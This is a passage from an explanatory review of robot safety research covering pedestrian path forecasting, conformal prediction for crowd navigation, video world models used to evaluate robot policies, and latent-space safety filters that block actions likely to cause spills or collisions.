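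A narrower task is to predict whether a pedestrian is about to cross the road. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) matched the best published accuracy on PIE, a standard set of dashcam footage. But models trained on both PIE and a similar set, JAAD, scored substantially lower on each set than models trained on that set alone. Part of the drop came from leaving out the car's speed, which JAAD doesn't give as a number. The researchers suspect that overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of a single dataset, also contributed. This was a mild test, since the lower-scoring models had trained on footage from both sets.

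The training data has a bigger gap at night. Takken and You (2026) point out in *NightSteps* that PIE contains no night footage and that only 3 of JAAD's 347 clips show a street at night. They collected night clips from Amsterdam, Tokyo, Hong Kong, New York, Madrid and Buenos Aires. People predicted crossings in these clips with 88% accuracy, ChatGPT with 79% and Gemini with 60%. Specialised models reach 89% on JAAD and 93% on PIE, almost entirely in daylight, but Takken and You leave testing such models on the night clips to future work. A robot that relies on a model like these could therefore be outside its training domain whenever it works after dark.

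### Why recordings without a robot are not enough

All these tests concern where people will walk. To foresee its side effects, a robot must predict how its own movement will change where they walk. An ordinary forecaster estimates P(paths | past), while the robot must estimate P(paths | past, robot's plan) for each plan it is considering.

A recording of a crowd with no robot in it contains no reactions to robots, so a forecaster trained on it has to model the robot as another pedestrian, as a bollard, or as absent. Even with a robot in the recording, the forecaster can be wrong about its effects. If the robot only ever set off when the pavement was empty, nobody in the data would have stopped because of it, and a forecaster trained on those data could predict that setting off into a crowd is harmless. To learn how the robot's movements affect people, the forecaster needs data in which those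 movements don't depend on the people nearby.

For *PeRoI* (2025), Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues filmed a pathway and a university plaza from above with no robot, with a robot standing still, and with a robot that an operator steered along a predefined path. They labelled each person's response by hand. Some people walked around the robot, some ignored it, and some went up to it out of curiosity. A forecast that everyone will keep away would therefore be wrong about the curious people, who may stop where others need to pass.

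The dataset contains 15,461 paths with no robot and 2,948 with a stationary one, but only 260 with a moving one. The moving robot was always the same four-legged machine, which the researchers chose because it had attracted the most people while standing still. People may well react differently to a wheeled delivery robot they have seen many times.

Forecasters can include the robot in two ways. A joint forecaster predicts everyone's paths together, so if one person goes left, the predicted path of the person beside them changes too. An action-conditioned forecaster takes a candidate plan for the robot as an input and predicts how people will respond to it. The robot can run it once for "wait" and once for "go" and compare the results. The accuracy of both kinds is limited by the reactions in their training data. In the campus study in Austria, the forecaster also receives the robot's own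 path, but if that robot mostly kept out of people's way, the forecaster will have learned little about how people react to a robot that gets in their way.

### The freezing robot problem

Leaving out people's reactions can also make a robot too cautious. If it forecasts each person separately, its uncertainty about their positions grows with every second, until every way forward passes through somewhere a person might be. The robot then stops or makes pointless detours. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*.

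*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze in a crowd even if it knows exactly where each person would walk if the robot weren't there. When several people approach shoulder to shoulder, their paths leave no gap, so the robot has to go around them all. In practice, people make room for each other, and many will make room for a robot. In one cafeteria run, a robot that did not expect this swerved so far to avoid people that it hit a wall.

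Trautman's solution was a forecaster that predicts the movements of people and the robot together, assuming that they avoid each other. He tested it and the methods he compared it with in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At densities near one person per square metre, the joint forecaster did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that didn't expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

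If a joint forecaster correctly predicts that a man will step off the pavement to let the robot by, the planner will treat the path ahead as clear. Unless the planner also penalizes plans that make him detour, the robot will reach its goal faster by making people get out of its way.

### Effects that pass through drivers and cyclists

A robot has to predict a chain of events to foresee harm caused by other road users' reactions to it, such as the harm to the bus passengers in Tallinn. Suppose a delivery robot rolls off the kerb in front of a cyclist. The cyclist may swerve, the swerve may end in the car lane, and the driver behind may be too close to stop. If each of these three events has a probability of 0.3 given the one before, the probability of all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%, which is far too high for a manoeuvre that saves a few seconds.

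A forecaster that treats each road user separately can't predict this chain, just as Cruise's software in San Francisco did not account for a collision between a pedestrian and another car. Joint forecasts can, but they take a lot of computation. Six possible paths for each of five road users make 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations, and a forecaster that keeps only the most likely ones to limit computation may discard the dangerous one.

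Data on these reactions are also scarce. Agrawal and colleagues removed everyone moving faster than 2.7 metres per second to exclude runners and cyclists.

### Conformal prediction

A robot can also estimate how wrong its forecasts are likely to be and stay further from people when the likely error is larger. Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to calculate a region meant to contain the true outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Suppose a robot has recorded 99 errors in predicting where people will be one second later. To get a 90% region, it sorts the errors, takes the 90th smallest, say 0.5 metres, and draws a circle with that radius around its next prediction.

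The 90% holds if the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It then has a 90/100 chance of being among the 90 smallest. This is true even if the forecaster is bad, though the circles will be larger. But if the old errors come from a quiet suburb and the robot is now outside a railway station, the new error is more likely to be among the largest, and the 90% no longer holds.

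Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, handle such changes by adjusting the region after every step:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

α is the target miss rate, here 0.1. α(t) is the working value, and the region at step t covers a share 1 − α(t) of the past errors. err(t) is 1 if the person ended up outside the region and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. The table shows an invented run with γ = 0.05.

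| Step | α(t) | Share of past errors covered | Person inside? | α(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | Yes | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5% | No | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94% | No | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5% | No | −0.030 |
| 5 | −0.030 | Unlimited region | Yes | −0.025 |

Each miss lowers α(t) by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 10%. After three misses in a row, the region becomes unlimited for six steps. A robot that must keep out of every region would then have to stop moving. A smaller γ makes such swings rarer but slows the adjustment. Gibbs and Candès set γ to 0.005 in their experiments on predicting quantities such as stock market volatility.

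### Why a good average can hide a bad minute

Gibbs and Candès prove that over T steps the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (Tγ)

This holds no matter how the surroundings change. With γ = 0.005 and a starting value of 0.1, the limit after T predictions is 181/T. A robot that makes four predictions a second makes 115,200 in an eight-hour day, so its miss rate for the day will be within 0.16 percentage points of 10%.

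But suppose the robot spends the morning in a quiet district, where people walk so predictably that α(t) drifts up to 0.5 and its regions shrink, and then enters a crowded market. Each miss lowers α(t) by only 0.0045, so the robot can miss 112 times in a row before its regions become unlimited. For 28 seconds, every person it tracks could be somewhere it had treated as unlikely. Those misses are about 0.1% of the day's predictions, and the guarantee still holds. Such a run is most likely in a new place, where accurate regions also matter most.

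Coverage is also an average across people. If 5% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, a robot's predictions could fail to cover any of them, cover about 95% of everyone else and still reach 90% coverage overall.

A follow-up by Gibbs and Candès, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives limits for shorter periods if the distribution of errors is smooth enough. Its method runs several adjustment speeds at once and favours whichever has recently worked best. This shortens the period of poor predictions but can't remove it, because the robot has to predict wrongly before it can adjust.

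A larger prediction region makes the robot take a different route, and people respond to that route, so the region no longer matches how they move. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) therefore alternates between planning the robot's path and recalculating the regions for that path. It worked well across different crowd densities, but only in simulation.

### Crowd navigation with adaptive regions

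*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses adaptive regions to train a robot. The simulator contains 20 people and a robot in a square 12 metres wide. A forecaster predicts each person's next five positions, and the adaptive method draws a circle around each predicted position, aiming to contain the person's actual position 90% of the time. The policy receives the people's current positions, the forecasts and the circle sizes, and chooses the robot's velocity.

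The policy was trained with constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises reward while keeping a separate cost near a set limit. The robot earned 10 points for reaching its goal, lost 20 for a collision and gained a little for progress. The cost depended on how deeply it entered the space around a person or the circles around that person's next two positions. A multiplier on this cost rose when the average cost was above the limit and fell when it was below. The designer can therefore set how much intrusion to allow instead of guessing how many points to deduct for it.

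The researchers then changed the simulated crowd. The table compares their robot with CrowdNav++, an earlier learned method.

| Crowd | CrowdNav++: success | CrowdNav++: collision | Yao and colleagues: success | Yao and colleagues: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 86.11% | 13.81% | 96.93% | 2.93% |
| A fifth of people can walk twice as fast | 73.17% | 26.67% | 87.17% | 12.75% |
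| People follow a different avoidance rule | 92.48% | 7.52% | 98.96% | 1.04% |
| People walk in tight groups | 81.84% | 18.13% | 94.13% | 5.71% |

The new method did better than CrowdNav++ in every test, but the test with a different avoidance rule provides little evidence of robustness, because that rule made the task easier for both robots. With fast walkers, the new robot's collision rate more than quadrupled, to about one run in eight. Its advantage also shrank, from colliding about a fifth as often as CrowdNav++ in the familiar crowd to about half as often among fast walkers.

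Most of the improvement came from the constraint. With fast walkers, a version with neither the circles nor the constraint succeeded in 74% of runs. Giving the policy the circle sizes raised this to 77%, and adding the constraint raised it to 87%. Replacing the learned forecaster with the assumption that each person keeps walking at a constant velocity made almost no difference. A robot apparently gains little from information about its own uncertainty unless training penalises it for ignoring that information.

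This caution made the robot slower. In the familiar crowd, successful trips took 17.5 seconds, compared with 15.0 for CrowdNav++. In a separate test, a looser cost limit cut the time from 18.5 to 13.0 seconds but more than doubled the collision rate, from 2.8% to 6.2%.

The simulated people in these tests ignored the robot. The researchers also trained a version among people who avoided it. That version collided in 0.93% of runs when people avoided it, but in 49.52% when they ignored it. The version trained among people who ignored it collided in 2.93% of runs with such people and in 0.08% with people who avoided it.

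This is a warning about relying on cooperation, as Trautman's planner did. But it doesn't show that a robot can do without cooperation, because the simulated crowd had only about 0.14 people per square metre, roughly a seventh of the highest densities in Trautman's cafeteria. A forecast with several weighted paths can allow for both people who cooperate and people who don't. For example, it might give a high probability to a man stepping aside and a smaller one to him walking straight on while looking at his phone.

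Yao and colleagues also ran the policy, without further training, on a small wheeled robot on an outdoor terrace. In the examples they describe, the robot passed through sparse and dense groups of people and reached its goals. This shows that the system can work outside a simulator, but they give no success or collision rates for the trial, so we can't tell how reliably.

### Ellipses instead of circles

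Forecasts often get a person's walking speed wrong but their direction about right, so the errors lie mostly along the path, and a circle wastes space on either side. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) therefore fits an ellipse to the past forecast errors for each person and uses the adaptive method to set only its size.

The ellipse's shape comes from a 2×2 matrix. The matrix starts as the identity, which gives a circle, and each prediction error e adds eeᵀ to it. Suppose the last three predictions for a person were each one metre short along the street and exactly right sideways. The matrix then has 1 + 3 = 4 along the street and 1 sideways. The ellipse's axes are proportional to the square roots of these numbers, so it is twice as long as it is wide.

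Li and colleagues also changed the training so that the multiplier responds to the average cost of the worst 5% of runs. This puts more weight on rare but serious encounters, which an average over all runs can hide.

They tested their robot and Yao and colleagues' robot on three harder changes to the crowd. In the crossing test, 11 or 12 people walked across the robot's route at about 1.8 metres per second. In the merging test, people from both sides squeezed into a shared stretch of the route. In the third test, three quarters of the people sped up partway through.

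| Crowd | Circles (Yao and colleagues): success | Circles: collision | Ellipses (Li and colleagues): success | Ellipses: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 97.28% | 2.72% | 97.76% | 2.24% |
| Crossing flow | 70.64% | 26.80% | 77.68% | 21.36% |
| Merging flow | 77.36% | 19.92% | 84.80% | 13.28% |
| Sudden change of speed | 69.76% | 30.08% | 75.44% | 24.32% |

The ellipses helped most in the crossing and merging tests. But even the better robot collided in more than a fifth of runs in two of the three new crowds, though it had performed almost perfectly in the familiar one. The earlier robot also did far worse in these tests than in its designers' own. A method's apparent robustness evidently depends heavily on which changes the researchers choose to test.

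The study also found a period of low coverage that an average could hide. In crossing flow, ten seconds into a run, the circles contained the person's next position only 52% of the time and the ellipses 74%, against a target of 90%. After 20 seconds, both were back at about 90%, but that figure covers only the runs that lasted that long. Many had already ended, some in collisions. The researchers also capped the size of the regions, presumably to leave the robot room to move, and they acknowledge that the cap removes the guarantee of nominal coverage.

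The ellipses averaged 0.35 square metres, compared with 0.89 for the circles, so the robot with ellipses had more free space and used it to pass closer to people. In merging flow, it spent 6.1% of the time in places where people were about to be, compared with 4.3% for the robot with circles, so a robot can intrude on people more even when it has fewer collisions.

Li and colleagues ran the trained policy on the same model of small wheeled robot, without further training, using a laptop with no separate graphics processor. They show this in a video but don't report success or collision rates. The demonstration shows that the method needs little enough computation to run on a real robot, but the evidence that it is safer comes from the simulator.

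### What collisions and intrusions leave out

The two crowd studies measure collisions, how close the robot comes to people, how often it enters their future positions, and how long its own trip takes. Neither measures how long the robot delays people. In the main tests of Yao and colleagues, the robot couldn't delay anyone because the simulated people walked as if it weren't there.

The intrusion measure can also miss cases where people react to the robot. It checks whether the robot is in the path a person actually takes next. If someone steps into the road to avoid the robot, their actual path goes around it, so the measure records no intrusion. When the robot on the curb ramp in Pittsburgh forced Emily Ackerman's wheelchair over the curb, the measure would have recorded little or no intrusion.

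A better measure would compare each person's trip with and without the robot, which a simulator can do if its simulated people react to the robot. If a robot saves five seconds by making 20 people wait two seconds each, the crowd loses 40 seconds in total. That total would not show whether one person waited much longer than the rest.

Startled people are harder to include in these predictions. Agrawal and colleagues label a reaction as neutral if the person's path and speed hardly change, so someone who flinches and walks on can count as unaffected. They also discarded stationary or looping movement and paths shorter than 3.5 metres. These exclusions make sense for studying ordinary walking, but they could remove a person who stopped abruptly in front of the robot. A forecasting error also wouldn't capture the distraction that observers saw on real pavements.

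Disabled people are probably rare in the data, and the simulators don't represent disabilities. Most of the people in the *PeRoI* recordings were students and university staff. The simulated people are circles that differ mainly in size and speed, so the simulators leave out people who need a ramp, take longer to turn or can't step sideways. Training among people who ignore the robot may help a blind pedestrian who hasn't noticed it, because the robot learns to avoid people who don't move for it. But this training doesn't teach the robot not to wait on a kerb ramp that a wheelchair user needs.

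## Predicting physical consequences with learned simulators

Predicting whether a jug will tip over when a robot pulls the tray from under it requires a model of how things behave when the robot pushes, lifts or pours them, which a forecaster of people's movements doesn't provide. Many researchers now train such models on video. An action-conditioned video world model takes the current camera image and a planned sequence of robot movements, and generates the frames the camera would record if the robot carried out the plan. A person or another model can then check the video for harm before the robot moves.

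### From a picture and a plan to a video

The training data are recordings of robots, with the robot's position given for each frame. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) further trained Veo 2, Google's general video generator, on recordings of robots doing many kinds of task. Veo 2 had already learned from a large collection of videos and images how everyday scenes look and change.

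These generators learn by removing noise. The software compresses real frames, adds random noise to them, and adjusts a neural network until it can recover the originals, given the first image and the robot's later positions. To make a prediction, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until it has a video that fits the planned movement.

A developer could also generate a second video, from the same image, in which the robot stays still. The difference between the two videos would provide the estimate of the robot's effect that impact measures require. The studies below don't try this, and two generated videos may differ only because they started from different noise.

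A hand-built physics simulator calculates the future from equations instead. Engineers enter the shape, mass and friction of each object, and the software works out the forces. Objects don't vanish, and the simulator records each one's exact position, which let Ni and colleagues measure how far a coffee maker had moved. But somebody has to model every object first. Liquids, cloth and people are hard to simulate, and making the images realistic enough for a robot trained on real cameras can take months.

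A video model needs only a photograph of the new kitchen, but nothing in the model enforces the laws of physics. Choromanski and colleagues show a generated video in which a new object appears on the table while the gripper is handling a different one. The model also outputs only images, so someone has to spot the damage in them.

### Edited scenes and real props

The Veo study, published in December 2025, tested vision-language-action policies for a two-armed tabletop robot. In each test, the policy chose its next movements from the frames the video model had generated, and the model then generated what followed, for eight seconds in total. People then judged whether the robot had succeeded. The researchers ran the same tests on real robots, with more than 1,600 real trials across the study.

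One test in familiar scenes compared eight versions of the policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The success rates predicted from the videos ranked the versions accurately and rose almost linearly with the real rates. However, the predicted rates were too low, so the videos were more reliable for comparing versions than for estimating how often each one would succeed.

To create unfamiliar scenes, the researchers edited the photograph from the overhead camera with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, an image editor. They added a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or a new object for the robot to pick up. Another version of Veo generated the matching views from the other three cameras. The researchers then recreated the edited scenes on real tables.

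For the strongest policy, the videos put these four changes in almost the right order of difficulty. The toys mattered least, the cloth mattered more, and the new object mattered most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but with only four changes, a single surprising result could have moved it a lot. The ranking error was 0.06, or about 6 percentage points. To calculate it, we find each change's largest real gap in success rate with another change that the videos ranked in the wrong order, then average those gaps.

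When the researchers compared five policies, the predictions were most informative for the cloths and toys. All the policies did badly with new objects, which made the policies hard to tell apart. The videos showed one reason for the poor performance: when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, a policy reached for a banana, which had appeared in its training.

Choromanski and colleagues then used the same method to look for unsafe behaviour. They generated scenes and requests, and used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to select those that contained a hazard, could be understood only from the image and the request together, and left something ambiguous, such as which of two bottles the user meant. They left out obviously dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device, because a filter can reject those without a simulation.

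In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The generated video showed the gripper touching the hand. In another scene, the robot closed a laptop without first moving a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. When the researchers recreated these scenes with real props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

This is good evidence that a learned simulator can reveal a side effect of a particular policy before anyone stages the scene. But the study gives examples without reporting how many of the predicted hazards failed to occur in reality, or how many real hazards were absent from the videos. The second number matters more to a developer who has watched a hundred harmless videos and has to decide whether to put the robot in someone's home. Also, only the developers could act on the predictions, because the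 policy that touched the hand didn't use the video model.

### A near-perfect ranking

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) achieved the closest agreement with reality so far. They trained a video model on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, and tested it against RoboArena, a public ranking of robot policies based on real trials in many places. For each of eight policies, the model generated 30-second videos, each starting from the first image of a real trial. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, scored the resulting 4,186 videos. The policies' average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with their real scores, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

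That is strong evidence that the system can replace many real trials for finding which policy does its tasks best, but very weak evidence that it predicts side effects, mainly because the scale GPT-4o used to score runs didn't include harm. A run got 5 points if the robot completed the task, 2 if it only got near the object, and 0 if it did something irrelevant. The other levels depended on when the video broke down. A robot could therefore score 5 regardless of what it damaged on the way.

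Adding harm to the scale would not be enough, because rare events hardly affect an average. Suppose a policy breaks something in one run out of 200, and the video model never shows it. Of the roughly 520 videos per policy, two or three would be missing the breakage. Even if each of those should have scored 0 instead of 5, the policy's average would be wrong by only 0.025 points, and the correlation would barely change.

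A correlation also doesn't reveal errors that all the policies share. In about 100 videos that people checked, GPT-4o's scores were about one point too high on average, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had changed. Adding one point to every policy's score would not change the correlation of 0.989.

The video model also fails most often where side effects are most likely. Jeon and colleagues found that the scenes were usually stable until the robot touched something, after which the object might fall apart or turn into another shape. Their scale therefore gives partial credit for the progress a robot made before the video broke down. This raised the rank correlation to 0.970, compared with 0.922 for a simple success rate. But it did so by making the score depend less on what happens after contact, which is the information a robot needs to predict whether a glass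 will fall.

The researchers also edited the starting images to look like spacecraft, mines, operating rooms and other places where testing is difficult. The policies' scores in these scenes still correlated at 0.970 with the RoboArena ranking. However, RoboArena's trials took place in ordinary settings, and no real robot ran in the edited ones. The result therefore shows that changing the background hardly changed the predicted ranking, but it doesn't show that the predictions were accurate for the edited settings.

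### Training data with few accidents

Robot recordings mostly show successful demonstrations. A model trained on them learns that objects rise when the gripper rises, and it may predict this even when the gripper has missed. This bias is dangerous when the model is used to predict side effects, because it predicts a good outcome in the cases where something goes wrong.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, tried to correct this without recording new accidents. They trained a video model on 2,232 hours of recordings, then altered recorded movements so that the gripper ended up somewhere else, often missing the object, and had the model generate videos of the result. No real videos exist to compare these with, but people can still spot physical errors, such as a cup floating upwards with nothing holding it. Reviewers labelled such defects in tens of thousands of generated videos, and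 a vision-language model learned to predict their labels. The researchers then used the vision-language model's scores as a reward to train the video model further.

They measured the quality of the images in three ways. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the mean squared error (MSE) between predicted and real pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

in decibels, and higher is better. A PSNR of 23 means a typical pixel error of about 7% of the brightness range. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of the image, and identical images score 1. LPIPS compares the images as an image-recognition network represents them, and identical images score 0.

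The table compares DreamTrue, before and after the extra training, with two other models, DreamDojo and GE-Sim 2.0. The image measures come from recorded movements, for which real video exists. The defect rates come from 160 altered movements. Three people judged the models' videos of these movements without knowing which model had made each one.

| Model | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Videos with object defects | Videos with interaction defects |
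|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo | 19.27 | 0.812 | 0.163 | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 19.91 | 0.874 | 0.130 | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| DreamTrue before extra training | 22.66 | 0.928 | 0.099 | 31.9% | 48.1% |
| DreamTrue after extra training | 23.06 | 0.936 | 0.094 | 3.1% | 6.3% |

The extra training cut interaction defects from almost half of the videos to about one in 16, so a lack of recorded accidents doesn't necessarily rule out a useful simulator. With the extra training, the model produced 10 defective videos and GE-Sim 2.0 produced 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

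The table also shows that image measures can miss interaction defects. Before the extra training, DreamTrue scored better than DreamDojo on all three measures but had three times as many of these defects. A small object has little effect on an average over pixels. If an object that covers 0.2% of the image vanishes, and its brightness differed from that of the table it sat on by 30% of the range, the mean squared error rises by 0.002 × 0.3² = 0.00018. That lowers a PSNR of 23.06 to about 22.9, a smaller change than the difference between the two versions of DreamTrue.

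A realistic video is useless if the robot's arm in it doesn't follow the plan. DreamTrue draws the arm in its planned positions into each camera view and gives these drawings to the video model. This requires the camera's exact position, so the researchers corrected the camera data in their recordings, which reduced the error in the gripper's position from 7.7 to 4.6 pixels on one dataset. Normalised dynamic time warping compares the gripper's path in the video with the correct path while allowing for differences in timing. On this measure, DreamTrue scored 0.88 on altered movements, compared with 0.78 for GE-Sim 2.0.

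More faithful videos also gave better predictions of failure. In a test of 240 runs by four policies in a physics simulator, 144 failed. Videos from an earlier model, Ctrl-World, showed 26 of the failed runs as successes, while DreamTrue's videos showed 12 (8%) as successes.

The evidence about unfamiliar settings is much thinner. Li and colleagues show six clips from real scenes that were new to the model and six with a robot arm that was missing from its training data. The clips look plausible, but the paper gives no defect rates for them. The reward model also receives only the generated video, so it can penalise a floating cup but can't determine whether a cup that the robot bumps would really have slid or tipped over. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system may reward wrong predictions that look right, especially when something blocks the camera's view.

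### Errors that grow and predictions that come too late

A video model that generates a long video piece by piece builds on its own earlier frames, but during training it normally builds on real ones. A slightly blurred cup in one generated frame leads to a more distorted cup in the next, and after some seconds the scene may barely resemble reality.

Jeon and colleagues address this with a training method called Step Forcing. The model first removes some of the noise from every frame in a training clip, which leaves imperfect frames like those it will produce in use. It then learns to predict the correct frames from these imperfect ones. Part of the time it trains on real frames with added noise instead, because a model that learns only from its own flawed frames gradually loses the connection between an action and its effect. In a small test on videos of a robot pushing objects, the models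 trained on clips of 15 frames and then generated 29. In the later frames, Step Forcing had an LPIPS of 0.077, compared with 0.106 for a model trained only on real earlier frames.

Even so, RoboWorld's videos last 30 seconds and those in the Veo study last 8 seconds. A plastic bowl that a robot leaves on a warm hob may take several minutes to melt, so neither system's videos would show the damage.

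Speed is the other limit. RoboWorld generates about 15 frames per second, compared with under 6 for two earlier models that used the same number of noise-removal steps. Since 300 frames cover 20 seconds, it runs at about the speed of real events. This is fast enough to test policies in advance: repeating the RoboArena comparison took only 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. But a robot comparing ten three-second plans, one after another, would have to wait about 30 seconds before moving.

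### Stopping the spill before it is visible

A robot can save most of that time by not generating pictures. Many world models compress each camera image into a latent, a list of numbers that summarises the scene, and predict how the latent will change. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses such a model to build a latent safety filter. The filter checks every action that a policy or a human operator proposes and replaces the unsafe ones.

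The filter starts from a failure margin, ℓ(z), which a small network learns from images that people have labelled as safe or failed. It is positive if the latent z shows a safe scene and negative if it shows a failure, such as sweets on the table. But by the time the sweets are on the table, it is too late. The filter therefore also learns a value, V(z), which is negative if a failure is coming no matter what the robot does:

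V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

Here z′ is the latent that the world model predicts after action a. If the model's predictions involve chance, the formula uses the average of V(z′). The maximum means that the robot is assumed to act as well as it can from then on, and the minimum makes the value depend on the worst moment along the way. With an ordinary sum of rewards, several good moments could make up for one spill.

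In an invented two-step example, a robot holds an open bag of sweets by the wrong end. The current margin is 0.8. The robot can lift the bag gently or jerk it upwards, then stop or keep going.

| First move | Margin after the first move | Margin if it then stops | Margin if it keeps going | Value after the first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift gently | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | min(0.7, 0.6) = 0.6 |
| Jerk upwards | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 | min(0.5, −0.6) = −0.6 |

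The value of the current state is min(0.8, 0.6) = 0.6, so the robot can still avoid a spill. Right after a jerk, the sweets are still in the bag and the margin is 0.5, but the value is already negative. The filter allows an action if the resulting value is above a threshold, which was 0.3 in the experiments with a real arm. It therefore allows the gentle lift and replaces the jerk with the action it has learned is safest.

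Real latents contain hundreds of numbers or more, so nobody can fill in such a table for them. Nakamura and colleagues approximate V with reinforcement learning inside the world model, using a slightly modified formula,

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ · min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

where the discount factor γ makes the learning settle on a single answer. All the slow work happens in advance. In use, the filter predicts one step and looks up one value, and it ran 15 times a second on the real robot.

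In a simulated task, an arm had to pick up a block from between two others without knocking them over. It was allowed to touch and tilt them, so a rule against contact would not have worked. A block fell in 36% of runs without the filter and in 20% with it, and all the other runs succeeded. In one recorded failure, the value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, 14 steps before they were flat on the table.

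The researchers also tested a real arm with an open bag of Skittles. They deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the closed end. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, which works out to 11 of 15 runs without it and 4 of 15 with it. A well-trained policy spilled just one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter, so the filter caused no extra spills.

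The world model needed 150 recordings of the robot spilling sweets to learn this. Collecting that many recordings of spills is reasonable, but nobody will make 150 recordings of a robot crushing a hand.

### When the model predicts an escape that isn't there

The filter is only as good as its world model, and gaps in the training data can make it too cautious or not cautious enough. Nakamura and colleagues trained one model of a simulated car on data in which the car never turned right. The filter then classified a position as unsafe whenever the car could escape only by turning right, which is overcautious but harmless.

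The opposite error, predicting that an unsafe action is safe, is worse. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that had to stay out of a region it had never entered in training. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place outside. A filter that relies on such a prediction will let the car drive in.

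In the example with the sweets, suppose the model wrongly predicts that stopping after a jerk keeps everything in the bag, with a margin of 0.7. The value of the jerk rises to min(0.5, 0.7) = 0.5, and the filter allows it.

Seo and colleagues treat uncertain predictions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent, and measure how much the networks disagree:

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

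H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If every network predicts that a coin may land either way, they agree and u is close to zero. If each is confident of a different outcome, u is large. The margin then becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ(c − u)}

where c is a cut-off and κ a scaling factor. With c = 1, κ = 1 and a disagreement of 1.8, the false margin of 0.7 turns into −0.8, and the filter blocks the jerk again.

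The researchers set the cut-off by conformal prediction, using recordings similar to the training data. This limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar movement for an unfamiliar one. It doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar movements the filter will miss, because the calibration data contained none. In a test with the simulated car, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of unsafe states, but with a cut-off just 0.3 higher it recognised 43%. A method that checked only whether the predicted scene looked familiar recognised 56%, presumably because a false prediction often looks like an ordinary scene.

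In a simulated task where an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, the task policy alone failed in 41% of 1,000 runs. The plain filter reduced this to 30%, and the uncertainty-aware filter to 20%. The uncertainty-aware filter left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 1% for the plain filter. Another version, which counted ordinary randomness as uncertainty, failed in 18% of runs but left 28% unfinished. On a real arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 recorded runs in which the tower had collapsed, and fewer towers fell with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the plain one.

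All of this assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and encounters no unknown disturbances or visual distractions. In a new kitchen, that assumption may be false from the first frame.

### Hazards the camera or the latent misses

Measuring how much networks disagree doesn't help if none of them has the relevant information. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a real robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. A safety filter that received both ordinary and infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter that received only ordinary images left the pan on the heat in 85% of trials.

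The robot doesn't necessarily need an infrared camera during operation. The researchers trained another model to predict both ordinary and infrared images from ordinary images alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, apparently because the model had learned that lifting cools the wax. The model still couldn't determine how hot the wax was, so the filter lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures.

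Kim and colleagues also had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can't show in advance whether tilting the bottle will cause a spill. For more than half of the movements that caused one, the camera-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20%. With a touch sensor in the gripper, the model made this mistake only once. They then used conformal prediction to set the predicted spill probability at which each robot would stop, which was 2% without the touch sensor and 24% with it. Each robot then spilled rice in 14% of runs with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, which was harmless to tilt, the robot with the touch sensor completed the movement in 60% of runs and the camera-only robot in only 18%. Calibration made the camera-only robot about as safe as the other, but only by also preventing most harmless movements.

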